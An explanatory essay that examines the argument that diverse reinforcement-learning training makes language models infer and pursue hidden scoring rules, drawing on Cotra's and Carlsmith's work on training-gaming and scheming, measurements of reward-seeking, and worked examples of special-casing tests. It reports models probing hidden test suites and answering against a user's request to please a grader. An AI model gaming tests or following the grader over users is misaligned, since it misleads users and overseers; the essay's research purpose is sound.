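# Does training on many tasks with hidden scoring rules produce a model that works out the rule and pursues it?

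## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Developers of large language models now use this method to train a single model on a great many tasks, including mathematics, programming and answering questions. The Bayes-optimality argument holds that a model trained on thousands of tasks, each with a scoring rule it can only partly observe, will score best if it works out the rule from the available evidence and acts on it. Proponents conclude that stronger and more varied training pushes models towards seeking the approval of whatever scores them, even where their developers wanted something else.

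### Training one model on many tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it can already write and follow instructions when reinforcement learning begins. It helps to think of the model as a *policy*, a rule that maps everything observed so far to a next action, such as a few characters of text, a command or an edit to a file. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, with a score at the end. The *grader* is the process that assigns the score, such as a suite of automatic tests, a human rater or a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings). The *scoring rule* is the function the grader applies.

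After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm makes an *update*, a small change to the network's numerical weights. In the basic method, it strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice for language models. Every action in the episode then gets the same credit. If a model writes early on that "the tests probably include an empty list" and its code later passes, the update strengthens the remark along with the code. Only repetition over many episodes separates the actions that earned the reward from those that happened to accompany them.

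The *task distribution* is the collection of training tasks together with how often each one comes up. If task $k$ comes up with probability $p_k$ and has scoring rule $R_k$, the expected score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_k p_k \, E[R_k \mid \pi],$$

which is the policy's average score on each task, weighted by how common the task is. The same weights have to serve for every task in the sum. The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the one that makes $J$ as large as possible using only what it can observe. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

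### A coding task with a partly hidden rule

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses short exercises to study language models. One exercise is to write a Python function that takes a list of user objects and returns the names of the users whose role is "admin". Suppose a developer uses this exercise in training and grades the function with unit tests that the model never sees. Unit tests are small programs that run the function and compare its output with an expected answer.

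The request leaves open what the function should do with a user who has no role, whether "Admin" with a capital letter counts, and whether a name that occurs twice should appear twice. Each set of answers amounts to a different scoring rule, and all of them fit the request. The score may also depend on more than correctness. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines software tasks whose reward depends on how efficiently the code runs, whether a compiler or a human reviewer finds bugs, and what evaluators think of the style. A prompt would seldom specify how much each of these counts.

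Developers have ordinary reasons for hiding tests from the model. A model that could read the expected answers could return them without solving the task. When a person or a reward model does the grading, there may be no written rule to show.

Still, the rule is rarely hidden completely. The wording of the request, a sample test left in the folder, the style of the surrounding code and long experience of similar exercises all give clues about what the grader will check. *Score inference* means using such evidence to estimate which rule applies. Some models also actively look for such evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about a hidden test suite.

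Most score inference is competent engineering. Tests include empty lists because real users have them, and a programmer who anticipates this case writes better code. Score inference is a problem only when passing the tests requires something other than what the code is meant to do, for example because a test contains a mistake.

### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers train one policy on many tasks whose scoring rules are partly hidden from it.
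2. The policy with the highest expected score infers each rule from evidence and acts on it.
3. Training moves policies towards that optimum, and more training moves them further.
4. A policy that behaves this way does so by representing the scoring rule.
5. Such a policy is grader-seeking, so it follows the score where the score departs from what the designers wanted.

Premise 1 describes current practice and leaves little to dispute. Premise 2 is a mathematical claim that holds only under some conditions. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay with a toy model of how reasoning about reward spreads during training, treats such reasoning as always advantageous only if the model is intelligent enough, the evidence allows it to infer the reward function, and long reasoning carries no penalty. If the cues reveal nothing about the rule, the model cannot infer it, and the best policy is to do whatever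 scores best on average.

Premise 3 is about algorithms, because a best policy can exist without any actual training run getting near it. Premise 4 moves from behaviour to mechanism. The same essay gives the limiting counterexample of a model that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment. Such a model would score perfectly while containing nothing that corresponds to a scoring rule. Variety matters to the argument because a table for a handful of tasks is short and works as well as inferring the rule, while a table for a vast and changing collection is hard to store and useless on new tasks.

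The worrying part of the conclusion depends on premise 5, which is also the premise least closely tied to the mathematics. It concerns cases where the score conflicts with what the designers intended, and these may be rare or absent in training. A reader can accept that the highest-scoring policy infers the rule, and even that training finds such a policy, and still doubt that the policy would pursue the score against the designers' intentions.

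### Who has argued for it

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and how its evaluators think. The evaluators make mistakes, and when Alex knows better than they do, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they already believe. Cotra therefore expects Alex to end up "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever it conflicts with maximising reward.

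Cotra comes closest to the Bayes-optimality argument when she replies to people who hope that variety will solve the problem. They suggest drawing feedback from many kinds of evaluators, or having Alex talk to a Democrat while a Republican does the scoring, so that individual biases cancel out and leave honesty. Cotra grants that a model may often manipulate less when it can't tell who is judging, but she expects Alex to pick up cues about what kind of person is likely to evaluate the episode and whether the episode is a trick. She argues that a few fixed heuristics would do nearly as well as thinking about the score under narrow training, but that under very diverse training a model does better by working out how to maximise reward in the current episode. This advantage, she argues, grows with the share of situations unlike anything the model has met. Her argument states premises 1 and 2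 informally and adds an expectation about training.

She defends the expectation, premise 3, against the suggestion that honesty or obedience might be a simpler strategy, which training would favour even if it earned somewhat less reward. She replies that gradient descent, the procedure behind the update, may well fall short of the optimum in many strange ways, but probably not in the ways most convenient to us. She says she would change her view if researchers could reward a model that can recognise red for approaching red objects, correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, and repeat this kind of success many times in different domains. Asking for this evidence is a fair challenge to anyone who counts on a particular benign bias. It does less to support premise 3, since training could fall well short of the optimum without anyone being able to predict how.

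If developers removed every training situation that rewards dishonesty, honesty would score as well as playing the training game. Cotra leaves open which of the two training would then produce, though she leans towards playing the training game. She also finds it "very plausible" that Alex would finish training with motives other than reward, much as evolution selected humans for reproductive success and they ended up wanting companionship and prestige.

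Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the ideas more finely. His main subject is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, and he compares it with other kinds of model. He calls a model a training-gamer if it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims to do well on some part of that process. He likens it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. A *terminal* training-gamer, which Carlsmith also calls a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", aims to do well for its own sake. An *instrumental* one aims to do well as a means to something else, like an engineer who wants a good review in order to get a raise and a nicer house.

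The restriction to the episode is deliberate. Carlsmith defines an episode, roughly, as the stretch of time whose consequences training actively pushes the model to care about. In a simple coding exercise, an episode is one attempt at one task. A model that wanted to maximise its reward over all time would be different and more ambitious, and he thinks people move too quickly from one idea to the other.

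Carlsmith thinks it is natural to single out the hypothesis that ordinary training produces reward-on-the-episode seekers, for two reasons. First, goals of this sort lead to high-scoring behaviour, especially in a model that understands its situation. Second, developers can expose many rival goals by building tasks where pursuing those goals does not earn high reward. For example, a model driven by curiosity does badly on a task where curiosity is not rewarded, and training then weakens its curiosity. But he agrees with Alex Turner, a critic of the idea, that the structure of reinforcement learning does not determine which goals a model acquires.

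The most direct recent statement of the argument comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They describe tracking the grader's preferences as "a general strategy that scores well across many environments", so they expect continued reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover and rely on it. They report that grader-following trended upward over one OpenAI training run, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in an open model. Højmark and colleagues call the disposition reward-seeking and measure it as something that varies in degree and with context. A model might rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat and reason about graders only when a task resembles its training environments. In that case, premise 5 could hold for coding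 but not for conversation.

A second argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that training produces an optimal model. Redwood Research suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought may become more common simply because training reinforces them in more situations. If so, reasoning about the score could become common even in a model that is far from Bayes-optimal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring pressures of this kind.

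### Inferring a score, acting on it and valuing it

Much of the disagreement depends on three things that are easy to confuse. Suppose the folder in the admin exercise contains one visible test that mistakenly expects the names in capital letters. The user plainly wants them as stored.

A model *infers* the score if it works out that capitals will pass the test. It need not act on this, and may instead return the names as stored and point out that the test is faulty. Højmark and colleagues allow for this case, in which a model can reason about oversight and then ignore the grader's preferences in favour of other values, or even act against them.

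A model *acts on* the score if its belief about the test changes what it writes. Here, that would mean it returns capitals but would have returned the names as stored if it had thought the test expected that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives another example. A user asks a late checkpoint (a saved copy) of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the behaviour but isn't evidence of how common it is.

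A model *values* the score if it wants it, which is hard to judge from the code alone. The model that returned capitals may care about passing for its own sake. It may want to pass so that training leaves its other goals alone. Or it may not care about the grader at all, and be trying to help a user whose wishes it wrongly inferred from the test. In that last case the model is not grader-seeking, although its output is identical. Højmark and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in early experiments and avoided it by giving models beliefs in which the grader wants one thing and users or developers want the opposite.

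A model can score highly without working out the scoring rule. One game-playing agent learned to circle endlessly in a boat race, crashing into targets for points, with no notion of a grader. A language model could develop a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, and be rewarded for it without ever reasoning about where the reward comes from.

In premise 5, *grader-seeking* means letting beliefs about what the grader rewards guide behaviour, even against what users or developers want. A grader-seeking model must therefore infer what the grader rewards and act on it, but it need not value satisfying the grader for its own sake. This definition is enough for the conclusion about training, but the motive matters a great deal for predicting what a model does once nobody is grading it. A model that tried to satisfy the grader only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue when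 the grader can no longer affect it.

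## What the highest-scoring policy does when the scoring rule is hidden

Premise 2 is that the highest-scoring policy infers each scoring rule from evidence and acts on it. The core of this premise has a short proof. If a policy can get evidence about the rule without losing score, using that evidence never lowers the best achievable average score, and raises it whenever the evidence would change the best action. How much the policy gains depends a good deal on whether it sees any scores while it is still working. A game shows points after every move, but a language model usually finishes its answer before it is scored, so it has to rely on other clues.

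### Updating on evidence about the rule

Suppose training picks scoring rule $k$ with probability $p_k$ at the start of an episode and does not reveal the choice. The $p_k$ are the *prior* probabilities. They aren't anybody's opinions, since they record how often each rule comes up in training. Let $h$ stand for everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of each rule in the light of $h$:

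$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{p_k \, P(h \mid k)}{\sum_j p_j \, P(h \mid j)}.$$

Here $P(h \mid k)$ is the probability of the observations in $h$ if rule $k$ applies and the policy acts as it did. A rule becomes more probable when the observations are more likely under it than under the other rules. The policy's actions are not evidence about the rule, because the policy chose them without knowing it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) handles this formally by treating actions as interventions and updating only on observations.

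Now take the simplest possible task, in which the policy sees some evidence $h$, takes one action $a$ and receives the score $R_k(a)$. A policy that ignores the evidence has to act the same way every time, so the most it can earn on average is

$$\max_a \sum_k p_k R_k(a).$$

A policy that uses the evidence can pick a separate action for each $h$, and can earn

$$\sum_h P(h) \, \max_a \sum_k p(k \mid h) \, R_k(a).$$

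This total is at least as large as the other, because a policy that can vary its action with $h$ can also take the same action after every $h$. The totals are equal only if a single action is best after every $h$ that can occur. Otherwise every policy with the top score must respond to the evidence, which is premise 2.

In longer episodes, the same reasoning starts at the last action and works backwards. But early actions can change what evidence the policy has later, so an action may be worth taking for what it reveals.

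### Levers that pay out as the policy plays

A small gambling problem shows how this works when scores are visible. There are two levers, and each pull gives one point or nothing. Each lever has a fixed success rate that is hidden from the policy, and every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The policy gets two pulls and receives the result of each. Every possible pair of success rates is a scoring rule here.

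Before the first pull the levers look identical, so that pull earns 1/2 on average whichever lever the policy chooses. With a uniform prior, a lever that has paid $s$ times in $n$ pulls has an expected success rate of $(s+1)/(n+2)$. One success therefore raises the estimate for that lever to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3, while the untouched lever stays at 1/2. The best policy stays after a success and switches after a failure. Successes and failures on the first pull are equally likely, so the second pull earns

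$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{7}{12},$$

and the two pulls together earn $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{7}{12} = \tfrac{13}{12}$, or about 1.08. A policy that ignores the first result earns 1.

A player who knew both success rates would pull the better lever twice and average 4/3. The Bayes-optimal policy can't match this, because it has to use a pull to learn about the levers. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states that the expected score with full knowledge is generally an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal policy's expected score, and that the two are equal in special cases, such as when the prior already puts all its weight on the truth.

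In this game, the policy gained information without giving up any expected reward, since the first pull had to go to one of two identical levers. Suppose instead that one lever is known to give a reward 55% of the time. With a single pull left, the policy should choose the known lever, which has an expected reward of 0.55 against 0.5. With two pulls, playing the known lever twice gives an expected total of 1.10. Trying the unknown lever first, and staying with it only if it gives a reward, yields $0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55$, or about 1.108. The best policy therefore starts with the unknown lever, even though its expected reward on that pull is lower. The same is true whenever the known lever's chance of reward is below 5/9, or about 0.56. With three pulls, this limit rises to about 0.59.

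*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point for the general case: exploration is more useful in longer episodes, because the policy has more time to use what it learns. It adds that only some uncertainty is worth reducing. For example, a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen benefits from learning where the food is, but not from studying the decorations on the wall.

### Making the posterior part of the state

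The standard model of a task with many steps is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards, and the current state has to contain everything that matters for the future. The lever game breaks this requirement because the machine looks the same before both pulls, but the best second pull depends on the result of the first.

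The *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* restores the requirement by adding the posterior to the state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis, studied how to compute decisions in processes of this kind, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the formulation to it. The enlarged state is a pair $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is the posterior. The reward for an action is its average reward under $b$, and Bayes' rule determines how $b$ changes after each observation. If $V_t(s,b)$ is the most that any policy can expect to earn from step $t$ onwards, then

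$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_k b(k) \, R_k(s,a) + E\big[\, V_{t+1}(s',b') \mid s, b, a \,\big] \Big\},$$

where $s'$ and $b'$ are the state and posterior after the next observation. The sum is the score the policy expects right away. The expectation that follows it covers the rest of the episode, including whatever the policy gains by knowing more. Curiosity earns no separate bonus: information counts only insofar as it leads to higher scores later.

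The policy needs to keep only the parts of the posterior that affect its choices. For the two levers, four numbers are enough in a game of any length, namely the counts of successes and failures on each lever. In the game with two pulls, the policy needs to remember only whether the first pull succeeded. Ortega and colleagues describe the memory of a well-trained system as a summary that keeps whatever past information helps predict the future and may discard the rest.

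*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the formalism to reasoning by language models. In its illustration, a problem has four equally likely candidate answers, and only one earns a reward of 1. A policy that cannot respond to feedback gets 1/4 on average, while one that can try a candidate, see that it earned nothing, backtrack and try another gets 1. This gap grows exponentially with the depth of the search, which Zhang and colleagues offer as a reason why a model might benefit from reconsidering its reasoning partway through a problem. But the illustration assumes that the policy sees the reward for each candidate it tries, and they note that no reward is available when the model is in use.

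*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes exact solutions to the equation as intractable outside a few special cases. For a finite list of hidden tasks, *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Premise 2 is unaffected because it requires only that the best policy exists, but we shouldn't expect any real network to match that policy exactly on large problems.

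### A coding task that shows no score until the end

When a language model trains on coding tasks, the score usually goes to the training algorithm after the episode and never appears in the text the model reads. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement for the robot cook. The manufacturer fits its test kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters and water damage, and computes rewards from their readings. The robot never sees these readings, but it can learn to respond to things that tend to go with high reward. The tutorial's kitchens differ only in how they behave, while in coding the model is also uncertain about what counts as a good result.

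A hypothetical set of bug-fixing tasks has two scoring rules. Rule A, used in 60% of the tasks, counts only the tests the model can see. Rule B, used in the other 40%, counts hidden tests. The model can *repair* the bug, or it can *special-case* the visible tests by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers. Special-casing scores 1 under rule A and 0 under rule B. Repair scores 1 under rule B but only 0.7 under rule A, because some visible tests contain mistakes and a correct program fails them.

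If the model has no evidence about the rule, special-casing scores 0.6 on average and repair scores $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.82$, so the best policy always repairs.

Now suppose that some task folders contain a leftover script that runs only the visible tests. The script is there in 80% of tasks with rule A and 30% of tasks with rule B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rule A when the script is present is

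$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.48}{0.60} = 0.8,$$

and when the script is absent it is $0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3$. The expected scores change accordingly.

| What the model finds | Share of tasks | Probability of rule A | Special-casing earns | Repair earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script present | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Script absent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

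The highest-scoring policy special-cases when it finds the script and repairs the bug when it doesn't. It averages $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.91 = 0.844$, compared with 0.82 for a policy that ignores the script.

The higher-scoring policy scores less than 3% more than a policy that ignores the script, but it behaves very differently. It repairs 40% of the bugs, while the policy that ignores the script repairs all of them. In 12% of all tasks, the higher-scoring policy finds the script, special-cases the tests and scores nothing because the grader was using rule B. Training may or may not pick up so small an advantage, but the policy with the highest score is optimal by definition, however small the margin.

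The result also depends on the mix of tasks. Special-casing beats repair only if the probability of rule A exceeds $1/1.3$, or about 0.77, and finding the script raises it just past that point. If the developer cut the share of tasks with rule A from 60% to 50%, the same script would raise the probability only to about 0.73, and the best policy would go back to repairing everything. Ortega and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal policy is tailored to the tasks it trains on. A policy that is optimal for one collection of tasks may not be optimal for another, or for what users later ask of it.

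### Replacing many rules with their average

After the model in the coding example looks for the script, it learns nothing more before it acts. Its best choice then depends only on each action's average score, not on which rules produced that average.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this while studying how to infer an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. They assume that rewards depend only on which states the policy visits, and that the effects of actions are known. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the number of times it can expect to visit state $s$, with later visits counting for less if the task discounts the future. Its expected score under rule $k$ is then $\sum_s d_\pi(s) R_k(s)$. If the policy gets no feedback about the rule along the way, its visits can't depend on the rule, so $d_\pi$ is the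 same for every $k$. Averaging over the posterior gives

$$\sum_k p(k \mid h) \sum_s d_\pi(s) \, R_k(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \Big[ \sum_k p(k \mid h) \, R_k(s) \Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a single reward function, the *posterior-mean reward*. The equation holds for every policy, so the policy that is best for the posterior-mean reward is also best for the original problem, where the reward is uncertain.

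Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, reach the same result in one line and use it as a training method, since it turns a problem with many possible rewards into an ordinary one with a single reward. They compared two ways of training a policy to steer to a goal past zones that might carry a penalty. One used the averaged reward, and the other drew a new reward function for every episode, much as premise 1 describes. Both methods reached the highest possible score when steering a simple point, and averaging was slightly faster, probably because it involves less noise. Neither method reliably reached the goal when steering a car.

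The mathematics establishes only that the best policy must respond to evidence *as if* it had inferred the rule, which limits what premise 2 can mean. The developer in the coding example could replace rules A and B with a single rule that depends on whether the script is present. That rule would always give 0.80 for special-casing and 0.76 for repair when the script is present, and 0.30 and 0.91 when it is absent. The best policy would be the same. A model could also reach the full 0.844 by following the instruction "script present, special-case; script absent, repair", without estimating either rule's probability. Premise 4 addresses whether a model that behaves this way has some internal representation of the rule.

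### Where averaging fails

Averaging the rules at the outset is no longer enough to find the best policy once the policy can see rewards during the episode. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, study tasks in which a hidden draw at the start of each episode selects one of several reward functions. They point out that the best policy depends on the sequence of earlier rewards, so the average reward is not enough to find it.

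In an extreme version of the lever game, one lever always gives a point and the other never does, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Before the first pull, each lever's expected score is 1/2. A policy that relies only on this average has no basis for preferring either lever, and earns 5 points on average in ten pulls. If the policy instead uses the first result to identify the good lever and pulls it the other nine times, it earns 9.5 on average.

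A list of averages can't show how rewards are correlated, such as the fact that here a success on the left lever guarantees a failure on the right one. Kwon and colleagues work mainly with two equally likely reward functions. They show that one could reconstruct both functions from exact averages and exact correlations between the rewards for every pair of situations. Most of their paper is about estimating the correlations from limited data, which is hard because some pairs never occur in the same episode.

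A coding agent usually falls between the extremes. It doesn't see its final score, but it can run a visible test, read a configuration file or look at how earlier tasks in the same folder turned out. Each of these can shift the posterior, so the policy has to recompute the average after every observation and has a reason to look for more evidence.

### What it is worth to find out the rule

Suppose the model can find out for certain which rule applies, but doing so lowers its score by 0.05, perhaps because searching for the grading code uses up some of its limited time. It would then special-case under rule A and repair under rule B. Either way, it would score 1 before the deduction and 0.95 after it, compared with 0.844 if it relied on the script alone.

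The *value of information* is the increase in the best expected score that the information makes possible, before subtracting any score lost in obtaining it. The script has a value of $0.844 - 0.82 = 0.024$. Knowing the rule for certain has a value of $1 - 0.82 = 0.18$ if the model has no other evidence, and $1 - 0.844 = 0.156$ if it can look for the script anyway.

The value of being certain about the rule also depends on what the model has already found. Certainty raises the expected score by 0.20 (from 0.80 to 1) if the script is present, but by only 0.09 (from 0.91 to 1) if it is absent. If investigating reduced the score by 0.10, the best policy would investigate only when it finds the script, and would average $0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.91 = 0.904$.

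The model should investigate when the script is present, even though it is then 80% sure of the rule, compared with 70% without the script. The value of investigating depends on how many points a mistake would lose as well as how likely the mistake is. Special-casing under the wrong rule loses a whole point, while repairing under the wrong rule loses 0.3.

Similar trade-offs appear elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) uses a version of a classic puzzle with two doors. Opening the one with treasure behind it earns 10 points, and opening the one with a tiger behind it loses 100. Opening a door at random averages −45. If listening at the doors takes away 1 point and always reveals where the tiger is, listening first earns 9 (ignoring any discount for delay). In this puzzle the tiger's location is hidden and the scoring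 rule stays fixed, but the calculation has the same form as when the scoring rule is hidden. The puzzle also shows why copying experts can fail. An expert who already knows where the tiger is never listens, so a model that imitates the expert never learns to listen.

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the long-term value of reward information. They report that computing this value is intractable even for bandit problems, in which the agent only chooses which lever to pull, so they test rules of thumb instead. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers agents that see their rewards only when a separate monitor allows it, and that can plan to visit places where rewards are more likely to be visible. A coding agent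 that can run only some of the tests is in much the same position.

These results give a reason to expect a model to probe when probing lowers its score only slightly. When GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to probe a hidden test suite, it acted as a policy might if the information were worth more than the submissions. This doesn't establish that it compared the two, because a habit rewarded in earlier tasks would produce the same behaviour. A developer could make such probing less worthwhile by penalising it, and in the coding example the information gained would not make up for a loss of more than 0.20 in score.

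### A high average can hide a risk

All of these comparisons use expected scores. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) call Bayes-optimal agents *risk-neutral* because they consider only the average score and ignore how much scores vary. When the script is present, special-casing averages 0.80 but scores 0 one time in five, while repair averages 0.76 and never scores below 0.7.

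Grau-Moya and colleagues consider agents that subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the reward. If the penalty equals the variance, the score for special-casing drops to $0.80 - 0.16 = 0.64$ and the score for repair drops only to about 0.75, so a cautious policy with the same evidence would repair the bug. Eysenbach and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst-case score. In their example, the goal is a position on a line, and the penalty is the squared distance from it. Ten of the eleven possible goals lie towards one end and one lies at the other. The policy with the best average score stays near the ten and gets a large penalty when the goal is at the other end, while the policy with the best worst-case score goes to the middle. Premise 2 concerns average scores, so it applies to training that rewards the average and could fail under training that also penalises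 risk.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also call Bayes-optimal agents *ambiguity-neutral*, meaning that in an unfamiliar situation they act as if they knew the relevant probabilities and don't treat their own ignorance as a reason to be careful. Such a policy would still treat similar scripts in users' folders as evidence for rule A, even if the scripts were there for reasons unrelated to grading.

### When inference is worth nothing

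Working out the rule doesn't raise the model's score if the same action is best under every rule. Suppose the developer corrects the faulty visible tests and adds enough new ones that special-casing scores only 0.6 under rule A, while repair scores 1. Repair is now best under both rules, so the model gains nothing by knowing which one applies. The rules can still differ in every other way, including how low special-casing scores.

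Inference can also lose most of its value when one action does well under every rule. The model could repair the bug and then add an exception for each faulty visible test, returning the wrong answer that the test expects. Say this scores 1 under rule A and 0.95 under rule B, because a hidden test occasionally covers the same input under B. It averages 0.98 without any evidence about which rule applies, and it remains the best choice whether or not the script is present. Knowing the rule for certain would add only 0.02, so the model should not give up 0.05 of its score to get that knowledge. The best policy then deliberately writes wrong answers into the user's code, even though it no longer infers anything about which grader it faces.

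The evidence can also fail to distinguish the rules. If the leftover script were equally common under both, finding it would leave the probability of rule A at 0.6, and the best policy would repair every bug and score 0.82. A developer could make the script uninformative by giving every task an identical folder. The best policy would then treat every task the same way, but not necessarily honestly. If 80% of the tasks used rule A, a model with no evidence would do best by special-casing every time, which would score 0.80, compared with 0.76 for repair.

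Evidence may shift the probabilities without changing the best action. If the script turned up in 60% of tasks with rule A and 30% of those with rule B, finding it would raise the probability of rule A from 0.6 to 0.75. The best action changes only at 0.77, so the average score would stay at 0.82.

Finally, working out the scoring rule takes extra reasoning, which training may penalize. *Physics of RL* sets the condition that long reasoning carries no penalty, and the coding example shows why that condition matters. Reading the folder and thinking about the script gains the model 0.024 points, so if the penalty for the extra text is larger than that, the highest-scoring policy ignores the script and repairs the bug.

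## Experiments on whether training finds the Bayes-optimal policy

The best evidence for premise 3, that training moves policies towards the optimum, comes from *meta-learning*. Researchers train one network on many related tasks so that it adapts to a new one within an episode. On small problems where researchers can compute the best policy exactly, trained networks come very close to it. These problems are far simpler than the ones language models train on, and in nearly all of them the network receives its score after every action.

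### How sampling tasks leads to Bayesian behaviour

A training run does not compute a posterior, and Ortega and colleagues explain why it may not have to. The expected score $J$ averages over every task and everything that could happen in it, which is far too much to add up. Training replaces it with an average over $N$ sampled episodes,

$$J(\pi) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{k_n}(\tau_n),$$

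where $k_n$ is the rule in force in episode $n$, drawn with probability $p_{k}$, and $\tau_n$ is everything that happened in that episode. The network never receives $k_n$. It has to do well on average across all the tasks that could have produced what it has seen so far.

The simplest case is prediction. Suppose every training episode uses a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the network has to predict each flip. Among the episodes that begin with heads, the next flip is heads two-thirds of the time, because coins biased towards heads are overrepresented in those episodes. A network that matches the frequencies in its training data will therefore give heads a probability of 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, so the network doesn't need to be programmed with the rule.

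As with the levers, the right prediction depends only on the counts so far, so the network has to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails. To provide this memory, most of these experiments use a *recurrent network*, which passes an internal state from each step to the next and resets it when a new episode begins. Ortega and colleagues trained one with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. When they plotted its internal states, the states formed much the same grid as the counts of heads and tails.

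They give three templates for training of this kind. The first is the predictor, which loses more points the less probable it considered what came next. The second trains a network to imitate experts who already know which task they face. The result is a *Thompson sampler*, which chooses each action with the probability that the expert would choose it. If there is a 70% chance that the left lever is better, it pulls the left lever 70% of the time. The sampler explores reasonably well but does not maximise the score, and training it requires an expert for every task. The third template uses only rewards. The network estimates the future score of each action, acts almost at random at first and gradually commits to the actions with the highest estimates. If the training fully succeeds, the result is the Bayes-optimal policy.

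Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best possible network. They list several things that could prevent this, including the optimiser, too little memory and the kind of task. In the worst case, the number of different histories a network has to tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

Sampling also makes small advantages hard to detect. In the coding example, when the leftover script is present, special-casing the tests averages 0.80 and repairing the bug averages 0.76. Individual scores vary so much that a developer would need about 440 episodes of each kind to detect this difference at two standard errors. A training algorithm has to detect many such differences at once, with the same noise.

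Meta-learning can also happen without anyone planning it. Ortega and colleagues show that a learner with limited memory, trained on a single long stream of data, must keep returning to the same internal state. Each return in effect starts a new episode with a different hidden task. They say developers cannot easily control what such a system learns to adapt to, and call this an open problem in AI safety.

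### Two early experiments with levers

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on the two-lever game for 20,000 episodes, each with 100 pulls and new success rates. After every pull, the network received its last action and the reward. The researchers then froze its weights, so it could adapt only through its internal state, and tested it on 300 new games. It did better than Thompson sampling and another standard method, but worse than the *Gittins index*. This method gives each lever a score that combines its expected payoff with the value of what further pulls would reveal, and the player always pulls the lever with the highest score. The published curve averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run did worse.

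Wang and colleagues then removed only the reward from the network's inputs, and performance fell to chance. The optimal policy would do no better, because the levers look identical and the rewards are the only evidence about them. The result therefore does not show that networks need to see scores to infer a rule when a task contains other evidence, and a coding task contains a good deal.

In the same month, Duan, Schulman and colleagues tested a similar method on harder games in *RL²* (2016). Their network also received its rewards as input, and it kept its memory across several episodes of the same task. It got no separate reward for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes balancing exploration and exploitation as an implicit goal of maximising total reward over several episodes.

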